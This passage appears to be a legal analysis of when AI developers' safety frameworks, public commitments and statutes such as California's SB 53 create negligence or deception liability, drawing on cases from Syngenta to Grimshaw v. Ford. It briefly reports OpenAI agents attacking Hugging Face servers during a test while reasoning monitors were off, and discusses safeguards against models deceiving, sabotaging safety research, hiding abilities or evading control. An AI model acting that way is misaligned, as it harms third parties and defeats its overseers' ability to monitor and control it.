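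The developer might have a good explanation. New tests might have shown that the filter blocked thousands of vaccine researchers and hardly any attackers, or that a different safeguard worked better. AI developers learn quickly and revise their policies often, so a court would be wrong to treat every weaker version as an admission of negligence. Doing so would give companies a reason to keep outdated rules. A revision made months before a release, with published reasons and test results, could even be evidence of care.

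The hypothetical revision is much more suspicious, because it came after the tests and nine days before the launch. If emails showed that managers had dropped the filter requirement to beat a rival, the revision could hurt the developer more than breaking the rule would have. A broken rule may have been overlooked by mistake, but the emails would show that managers thought about the safeguard and chose to do without it. That would be useful evidence for punitive damages.

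The new wording would not lower the standard of care either. The Michigan Supreme Court repeated its old principle that companies may not "legislate away their responsibilities" by making rules. An unreasonable release would therefore remain unreasonable even if the developer revised its framework to permit it.

### When a broken rule might be enough

The dump truck case comes closest to treating a broken rule as enough to prove breach. The majority held that jurors could reasonably have found the driver negligent for operating without the alarm his company required, even though they had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil trial. But the jurors also knew that other trucks at the site had alarms and that the driver had not told the officer his was missing. The three dissenters thought the missing alarm was clearly not enough to prove negligence.

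The California court considered a violation of a company's own safety rule even more persuasive evidence of negligence than a departure from custom, because it also involves disobeying an explicit instruction. The court still left the jury to decide how much weight to give that evidence. In Michigan, a claim that alleges only a violation of a company's own rule fails before trial.

A real claimant would usually have more evidence than the broken rule. In the hypothetical, the victims could also show that the February tests had revealed the danger, that the filter was two weeks from completion, and that the developer had hurried to beat a rival. Together with the framework, those facts would make a strong case on breach in most of these states. Even without the framework, they would make a respectable case, so a Virginia jury that never saw it might still decide the developer had been careless.

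## When a public safety promise creates liability of its own

A developer's failure to follow its safety framework can help to prove that it was careless, but a claimant may also argue that the promise itself made the developer liable. A company that volunteers to protect people can acquire a legal duty to do it carefully. That duty could allow a claim to proceed even if a judge holds that developers have no ordinary duty to protect the public from criminals. A company that misdescribes its safeguards can also be liable for deception, even if it took reasonable care and nobody was hurt.

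### Volunteering for a duty

Suppose a neighbour offers to watch a toddler beside a pool, the father goes indoors, and the neighbour falls asleep. The neighbour had no duty to guard the child before making the offer. But the father went indoors because of it, so the neighbour owes the child reasonable care.

Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, turns this idea into a rule. The defendant must have undertaken to provide a service to someone, and should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect a third person. It must have failed to use reasonable care, and the third person must have suffered physical harm as a result. The claimant must then show one more thing, and there are three ways to do it:

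- the failure increased the risk of harm;
- the defendant had taken over a duty that the recipient of the service owed to the victim; or
- the harm occurred because the recipient or the victim relied on the undertaking.

The Restatement (Third) splits the rule into § 42, which covers harm to the recipient of the service, and § 43, which covers harm to other people. Both require only that the defendant knew or should have known that the service would reduce a risk of physical harm. Both also clarify that the risk must be higher than it would have been without the undertaking. Under § 43, reliance by someone other than the recipient or the victim can be enough.

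These rules fit a safety framework badly. The developer that released its model two weeks before the promised pathogen filter was ready could argue that it provided no service to anyone and merely described how it meant to run its own business. The victims might answer that the developer was offering protection to its customers or to governments, and that a pathogen filter exists to protect third parties.

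Even if a court accepted that answer, the victims would struggle to show an increased risk. Under § 43, the court would compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had made no promise, and the developer might then have released the same model with no filter. Breaking the promise left the public no worse off than silence would have done, unless somebody had dropped another precaution because of the promise. Releasing a model without a filter is more dangerous than releasing no model, but that danger falls under the ordinary duty of care discussed in *Brown*.

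The remaining issue is reliance. Most members of the public have never read a safety framework, and a vague belief that AI companies are careful is not reliance on a particular promise. Otherwise, almost anyone could sue over almost any published policy. Reliance by a business customer would support a stronger argument. A laboratory might have read the framework, decided that it did not need its own filter, and recorded the decision in its purchasing file. If a terrorist then used the laboratory's account, the victims could point to a precaution that the laboratory gave up because of the promise. They could also argue that legislators held back from regulating because of the promise, but they would have to prove what law would have passed and that it would have prevented the attack.

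The developer would reply that nobody should rely for long on a policy that the developer can rewrite. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. A customer that read the February version and suffered a loss in June would need to show that the promise was still in the policy.

Section 324A may pose a greater liability risk to outside testers than to developers. A firm that agrees to run a developer's biological tests before a release has arguably taken over part of the developer's duty to the public. If it runs them carelessly and passes a dangerous model, the victims would not need to show that anyone had read a safety framework.

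### The corn farmers' case

Farmers tried to base a legal duty on an industry policy in *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2017), before the US District Court for the District of Kansas. They alleged that Syngenta, a seed company, had sold corn with a new genetic trait before China approved it for import. The trait spread through the American corn supply, China rejected shipments, and prices fell. The plaintiffs had not used Syngenta's seed. They argued that the company had voluntarily undertaken to comply with the BIO Policy, which covered the launch of new genetically modified products.

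The judge rejected this theory before trial because § 324A covers physical harm and the farmers were claiming economic losses. The farmers argued that Syngenta had at least increased the risk of physical harm to their property, and that courts elsewhere had applied the rule to economic harm. But Kansas's supreme court had limited the rule to physical harm, and the federal judge had to follow that interpretation.

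The judge therefore never decided whether adopting an industry policy counts as an undertaking, or who may rely on one. *Syngenta* would be a serious obstacle in Kansas for businesses that lost only money when a cyberattack shut them down, but it would not bar claims by people made ill by a pathogen.

Another part of the ruling may matter more to AI cases. The farmers argued that Syngenta acted unreasonably in part by making misleading statements, and their experts testified that reasonable care included openness. The judge held that the farmers could not use an ordinary negligence claim to avoid the stricter requirements for claims about false statements. Jurors could not treat the alleged misrepresentations as negligent conduct, although the judge left open whether they could hear about the statements for another purpose, such as punitive damages. A claimant in Kansas who accuses a developer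 of both weak safeguards and false assurances would have to make the two claims separately.

The farmers' main negligence claim, that Syngenta had launched too early, survived. Syngenta (2017) announced a pending settlement that September.

### False statements about safeguards

A company can violate deception law even if it takes more care than any of its competitors, because liability depends on whether its statements were misleading. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Neither test requires negligence or a physical injury. Hurwitz and Lu call standards in such cases "representational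 anchors", and the term fits a safety framework that a court uses to check a company's claims about itself.

| Who sues | What they must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under the Unfair Competition Law | The statement was likely to deceive the public | Court orders, restitution and civil penalties |
| The FTC, under its own Act | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them | An order to stop, penalties if the company later breaks that order, and in some cases repayment to consumers |
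| A private person or group, under the Unfair Competition Law | A deceptive practice that cost them money or property | Court orders and restitution, but no damages |

Private claimants face limits that the government does not. They cannot sue under the FTC Act at all. In 2004, California voters added a requirement that private claimants have lost money or property, and in cases about false statements the courts also expect them to have relied on the statement. Someone who paid for a chatbot subscription because of a safety claim might get the money back. A family that lost someone to a pathogen could not get compensation this way, because restitution returns only what the defendant took. The four nonprofits suing five developers say that they had to divert resources to deal with the threat. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court accepted a similar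 argument from a doctors' association, provided that the spending was not simply the cost of the lawsuit.

*Syngenta* shows how hard reliance is to prove. The farmers also brought a federal false-advertising claim over a letter in which a Syngenta employee told customers to expect Chinese approval in March 2012. Of more than 100 farmers questioned under oath, one had seen the letter, and none said it had persuaded them to buy the seed. The claim failed because the farmers could not connect the letter to their losses.

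A specific safety claim is easier to disprove than a vague one. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. If OpenAI had told the public that these monitors covered every such test, the statement would have been false, even if the lapse was understandable. A statement that monitoring was important would have left little to disprove.

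A company that breaks a safety promise has not necessarily lied, since it may have meant to keep it. But the FTC has long treated broken privacy policies as deceptive, and it could try to treat safety frameworks the same way. A developer that publishes almost nothing about its safeguards is harder to accuse of deception. The FTC would have to call the developer's practices "unfair" instead, which requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. That test is much closer to the weighing a jury does in a negligence case. California's SB 53 separately bans certain false statements by frontier developers.

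### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating the two companies in the summer of 2026. The news came out on September 30, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On October 14 the agency sent each company a document demand more than 50 pages long. It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News.

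The request for marketing materials matters because a deception case would need statements that consumers saw, and an attack on another company's servers does not by itself deceive a consumer. With both sets of documents, the agency can compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A demand for evidence is not an accusation, and the FTC does not appear to have filed a complaint against either company by early December.

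On the day the FTC sent its document demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

Developers have also made safety promises to governments. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to them. In AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

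The word "undertake" would help a claimant relying on § 324A, but the same sentence calls the commitments voluntary. The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it published its reasons. A developer can therefore weaken its framework substantially and still say it has kept its commitments.

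Four more companies joined later, making 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not published a framework by November 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies, none of them from IBM, Mistral AI or Samsung, which had all signed in Seoul. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve, although every signatory had accepted that it should not develop some models.

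Breaking the commitments has had few consequences. In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, and asked for a timetable for future safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments. An earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023, had a similar weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether companies kept them.

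### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI made firmer promises in October 2025 because it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets and could have gone to court to oppose the plan. He told Fortune (2025) that he had secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized", and would not oppose it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that Delaware's attorney general had also issued a statement of no objection.

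The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) deals mainly with who makes safety decisions. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's power could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because the company has accepted in writing that a model may be too dangerous to release even if it passes OpenAI's own tests.

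OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework alone, but not the memorandum, which ends only if both parties agree in writing. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. In the framework, OpenAI says it will review the document at least once a year. The coalition Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that the text was 17 months old, but OpenAI might have reviewed it and changed nothing, and outsiders have no right to find out. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that within a year of the restructuring, a second director would sit only on the nonprofit's board. The coalition reported in September that OpenAI had not yet named one. The attorney general could take OpenAI to court if it missed that deadline.

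There is some evidence that the safety committee has used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. Its role before the Hugging Face attack is less clear. According to the coalition, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The duty to consider only the mission falls on directors and committee members, so Bonta would have to show that the decision reached them, or should have.

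Unlike frameworks on websites, the memorandum also contains proof that someone relied on the promise. Bonta stated in it that he was relying on OpenAI's representations when he agreed not to object. Victims of a later catastrophe might cite that statement under § 43, since another person's reliance can count. OpenAI would answer that the terms apply only to the parties and do not determine their rights in other litigation. The victims would also have to prove that Bonta would otherwise have blocked the restructuring, and that doing so would have prevented the catastrophe.

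## What changes when the law requires a safety framework

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027. These laws weaken the argument that a framework is only a voluntary promise to do more than the law requires. They may also let an injured person use negligence per se. Under that rule, violating a safety statute can itself establish breach if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. This argument is harder to make because each company still writes the framework it must follow.

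### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The Act deals with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

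- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot take a risk outside the Act by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answers, but it could still use that fact to dispute causation in a negligence case.

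SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models internally. The Legislature did not specify any threshold or safeguard. The law firm Ifrah Law notes in *New Laws for AI Developers* that SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's provisions on shutting down a model. SB 1047 was the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

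A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. The summary can be part of a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could still violate the duty to follow it.

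Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury or amounts to a catastrophic risk materializing, which helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the reporting rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, considers the narrower law a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

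The duty to follow a framework is broader than the duty to report incidents, because frameworks must cover internal use. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies before the attack, which could therefore be a violation of SB 53 if those policies were part of the framework the law requires. The caption of his complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, but "unlawful" practices under the unfair competition law can include violations of other statutes. The remedies Xinhua lists do not include SB 53's own penalty.

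The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The Act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other law and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. It is an open question whether a violation of the Act would help that person's case.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, 2026). The compromise adopted much of California's wording. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Large developers will then have to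 implement, publish and follow safety frameworks.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. It also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the department uses that power to specify safeguards, less will depend on what each company chose to promise.

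The Act could also change how New York courts treat frameworks as evidence. Under *Sherman* and *Gilson*, breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A claimant could argue that a framework is no longer just an internal rule once a statute requires the company to follow it. In New York, violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is generally negligence per se, so the parties would probably argue over whether a duty to follow one's own framework is specific enough.

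### Testing negligence per se in California

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant failed to use due care if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused death or injury to a person or property, the statute was designed to prevent that kind of occurrence, and the victim belonged to the class it was meant to protect. The judge decides what the statute was designed to prevent and whom it was meant to protect, and the jury decides whether the defendant violated it and whether the violation caused the death or injury.

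The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a reasonably prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. An honest and reasonable misreading of an unclear framework might therefore rebut the presumption, even though SB 53's duty to comply has no exception for such a misreading.

The table applies the four conditions to two cases. In the first, the earlier hypothetical, a developer releases a model on March 1 without the pathogen filter its framework requires, and a terrorist uses the model a week later. In the second, a developer leaves out a promised cyber safeguard, and a hacker uses the model to shut down a hospital network, killing patients.

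| Condition | Missing pathogen filter | Missing cyber safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of a statute | Met, if the filter requirement was in the framework published under SB 53 | Met, if the framework promised the safeguard |
| Causation | Met, if the filter would probably have stopped this terrorist | Met, if the safeguard would probably have stopped this hacker |
| The kind of occurrence the statute was meant to prevent | Strong, because the Act names biological weapons | Doubtful if the hacker directed the model, because the Act covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight |
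| The class of people it was meant to protect | Probably the public, whose safety legislators mention repeatedly | Probably the public |

The hospital's patients could point to the Act's findings, which list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of both malicious use and malfunction. A judge would have to decide whether that general finding outweighs the narrower definition.

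A low death toll could also complicate the case. Suppose the pathogen killed only 12 people because doctors contained it quickly. The developer could argue that the Act concerns incidents with more than 50 victims. The families could answer that the filter was meant to guard against a catastrophic risk, and that this risk was just as great on March 1 however the attack turned out. The families seem to have the better argument, because a precaution against mass death is also meant to prevent the first 12 deaths.

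California appeals courts have generally treated Section 669 as a way to prove breach, not as a source of duty. If a judge held that the developer had no duty to protect strangers from a terrorist, the section's presumption would not help the victims.

### Can a company write its own legal standard?

In an ordinary negligence per se case, legislators have set the standard of care, such as a speed limit that applies to every driver. SB 53 instead holds each developer to its own framework, so one may have to install a filter before release while another only has to consider "appropriate" safeguards. If both release equally dangerous models with no filter, only the first has violated the Act.

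A claimant could answer that the legal duty is the same for both companies, since each must do what it published. Governments already enforce safety plans that differ from one business to another. In *Zeigler Coal Co. v. Kleppe* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the government could enforce a coal mine's own ventilation plan as it would a national safety standard. A developer also has little reason to say its obligations surprised it, because it wrote the framework and can change it.

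The Act's findings could also give the claimant some support. Legislators wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks", so they evidently did not expect transparency to replace reasonable care. They also found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", which would help the claimant prove industry custom.

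The developers' best reply is that nobody in government approved the filter requirement. A federal official has to approve a mine's ventilation plan, but no California official has to approve a safety framework. Courts take the question of breach away from a jury because a public body has already answered it, and here only the defendant has. Courts in states such as Indiana have refused to let a company's own view of proper care replace the objective standard. It would be odd if California had replaced that standard through a general instruction that developers follow their own frameworks.

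The Act's history also favours the developers. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls it "very light-touch" and describes transparency as its means of ensuring safety. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away liability provisions. A judge might therefore be reluctant to use section 669 to restore that liability. But legislators also chose to preserve other legal remedies, and the presumption in section 669 was already part of Californian law, so their decision not to create a new claim does not necessarily show that they meant to weaken an existing one.

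A presumption would give developers another reason to write vague frameworks, or to keep a separate one for legal compliance, as OpenAI already does. A company worried about section 669 could put only modest commitments in its compliance framework and keep the demanding ones in its other framework. Claimants might reply that both are statutory frameworks, because the Act defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks.

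The Act also leaves unclear when a revised rule takes effect. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If the hypothetical developer dropped the filter requirement on February 20, it could release the model on March 1 and disclose the change as late as March 22. The victims would argue that the developer had to follow the published version until it published the new one. The developer would argue that the 30-day period allowed it to follow the new version before publishing it. Either way, the published reasons would become evidence of why the company dropped the requirement.

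The presumption seems most justified for a commitment that is specific, concerns physical safety and leaves the company no discretion, like the promise to have a filter before release. It makes little sense when the company has promised only to act "as appropriate", because jurors would first have to decide what was appropriate, the very question the presumption is supposed to settle. A cautious judge might refuse to apply the presumption even to the filter promise. The victims could still show jurors the framework under *Dillenbeck*, but they would have to prove carelessness themselves instead of leaving the developer to disprove it.

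No court appears to have decided the point by early December 2026.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned the meaning of a developer's framework. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against a High model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

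OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had explained the intended meaning in the system card. It said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its experts' judgment.

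The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

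If such a case reached court, a judge would have to decide how to interpret a rule that the defendant wrote. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they are more hesitant to penalise someone for violating an unclear law. A framework under SB 53 resembles both, because the developer writes it and can be penalised for violating it. Interpreting unclear wording against the developer would encourage clear drafting, but a developer that had sensibly limited a safeguard to the models that needed it could then be penalised for one badly written sentence.

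Even a proven violation would have helped few injured people, because the disputed safeguards concern a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Someone harmed by a criminal who used GPT-5.3-Codex as an ordinary hacking tool would struggle to show that the missing safeguards caused the harm.

The law may soon change. On November 18, 2026, California's governor announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state sets the content of the standards, the strongest objection to negligence per se will disappear. A court challenge could instead weaken the law. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is contesting a separate California law on training data under the First Amendment, and legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry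 that an appeals court ruling could affect other disclosure laws.

### Does obeying the law protect a developer?

Obeying a safety statute is usually evidence of care but not a complete defence. Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) explains that this is because legislators normally set a minimum, and a reasonable person sometimes does more. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent.

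California leaves some room for a defence based on regulatory compliance. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child developed Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness, after taking aspirin. His guardian could not read the English warning on the packet. The state's supreme court held that the maker had no duty to add a Spanish warning, because regulators had considered the subject and required only English. A developer would find that precedent hard to use, because California's legislators did not examine which biological filters are adequate and decide that each company's own choice was enough. They also stated that SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other law.

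Some legislators have proposed giving developers more protection. None of the three proposals in the table appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What the developer would have to do | Protection it would get |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate in June 2025 | Publish and maintain documents describing the model and how it should behave | Immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use the model to serve clients, unless the developer was reckless or worse |
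| Illinois SB 3444, introduced in 2026 | Publish a safety protocol and transparency reports | No liability for mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Have a state-approved private body certify the model | A defence to claims for personal injury and property damage |

The RISE Act would have little effect in the cases that safety frameworks address, such as terrorist misuse of a model, because it covers professionals serving clients. SB 3444 would matter most because it would remove liability for ordinary negligence in the catastrophes that developers warn about, so victims would have to prove recklessness. A system card showing that managers knew of a particular weakness and ignored it could then decide the case, whereas now it would mainly affect punitive damages.

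SB 813 has a better justification, since an outside certifier would have examined the model before the developer received any protection. Its value would depend on the certifier's independence, but developers would choose and pay their certifiers and might prefer lenient ones.

Developers have also sought more limited protection. OpenAI asked California to treat a company as complying with state requirements if it had signed the European Union's code for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds objected that this would let an outside framework replace the state's own authority. The final version of SB 53 lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's only for incident reporting, and only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Even OpenAI's broader proposal would have covered only regulatory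 compliance, not what a developer owes to people it injures.

Legislators can require frameworks without protecting developers from liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal bill by Ball (2025), would make the largest developers publish frameworks and have the FTC enforce the requirement. It would also leave injured people free to sue, on the view that tort law suits a fast-changing technology better than detailed regulation does. Several US senators have gone further and called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Congress could also displace state tort law.

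### The European approach

European law separates the regulation of frameworks from compensation more clearly. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they are doing so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, follow it, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that violate the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

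Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer has complied with the AI Act. A provision of the Act, quoted by Hurwitz and Lu, reserves that presumption for developers who follow official "harmonized standards". Even then, it concerns the Act's requirements and would not bar a victim's claim for compensation.

The main change for compensation is the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Software, including AI, counts as a product. Victims must prove a defect, their injury and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September, so the older rules cover it unless OpenAI substantially modifies it later.

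The directive makes a developer's internal documents more important. A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, although the court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or causation would be excessively difficult, the court presumes either one once the victim shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut each presumption.

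Breaking a framework would not automatically trigger the presumption of defect for violating mandatory requirements, because the code is voluntary. A victim would have to argue that the lapse also violated the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, and that this duty is a product safety requirement. This argument resembles the Californian dispute over section 669, but a European victim who lost the argument could still try to prove the defect another way.

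Victims of an attack would also avoid some of the arguments about criminals that developers could raise under American law. If a defect in the model helped cause the harm, a hacker's or terrorist's contribution does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. But the victim must still show that the model was defective, and misuse alone does not make it defective. The directive covers only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a business that lost money in a cyberattack would need another claim.

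A developer can usually avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defence would almost certainly fail if the developer's own system card had already described the weakness.

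## How companies' own risk documents have fared at trial

Juries have often been hard on companies that knew of a danger and left it in place. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fuel tank that had failed the company's own crash tests, and in March 2026 two juries ruled against Meta on consecutive days. These cases only partly support a claimant who relies on a system card, because in them the company had measured a fault in its product or people were already being hurt, whereas most system cards forecast harm that nobody has yet suffered.

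### Grimshaw v. Ford

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles an hour. The impact drove the fuel tank onto a flange or bolt near the rear axle, and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

Ford had crash-tested the Pinto's design before selling it. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the fuel tank leaked in tests at about 21 miles an hour, while several modified versions passed. Individual fixes cost between $1.80 and $9.95 a car. For a total of $15.30, Ford could have reinforced the rear, improved the bumper, smoothed the axle and added crush space, which would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision with a car the size of a Ford Galaxie at 34 to 38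 miles an hour. The plaintiffs could therefore identify the missing precaution and its cost, and show that it would probably have prevented the fire. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might run the attacker's requests through a filter to see whether it would have blocked them, but they would have no test as repeatable as a crash test.

They also had evidence of what Ford's managers knew. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management approved production knowing about the weak tank and the cheap fixes. A report, exhibit 125, supported his testimony. At an April 1971 meeting chaired by a vice president, Ford engineers recommended waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit tanks with protective "flak suits" or bladders, which would cost $4 to $8 a car. The delay would save $20.9 million across all Ford cars. Ford built the Grays' Pinto six months after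 that meeting.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation as well as the $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, less than 0.05% of Ford's net worth, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced sum. The appeal court found ample evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the probability of injuring its customers. It also held that jurors could hear Copp's claim that Ford had fired him for speaking out on safety, because it was relevant to the company's attitude. Ford said it had fired him for absences and poor work. A developer that dismissed an employee who had warned about a model could face similar testimony.

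The closest AI equivalent would be a failed test of a safeguard. For example, a developer's testers might repeatedly get past its pathogen filter with one method, and managers might launch the model without the cheap repair an engineer had proposed. The court in the Pinto case noted that when a prototype failed a fuel-system test, careful engineers in the industry redesigned and retested it. Safety frameworks call for similar steps when a model crosses a threshold. But rear-end crashes happen every day, so Ford could be sure that some Pintos would be hit from behind. A developer can be much less sure that a terrorist will try to use its model.

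### The memo that was not about the Pinto

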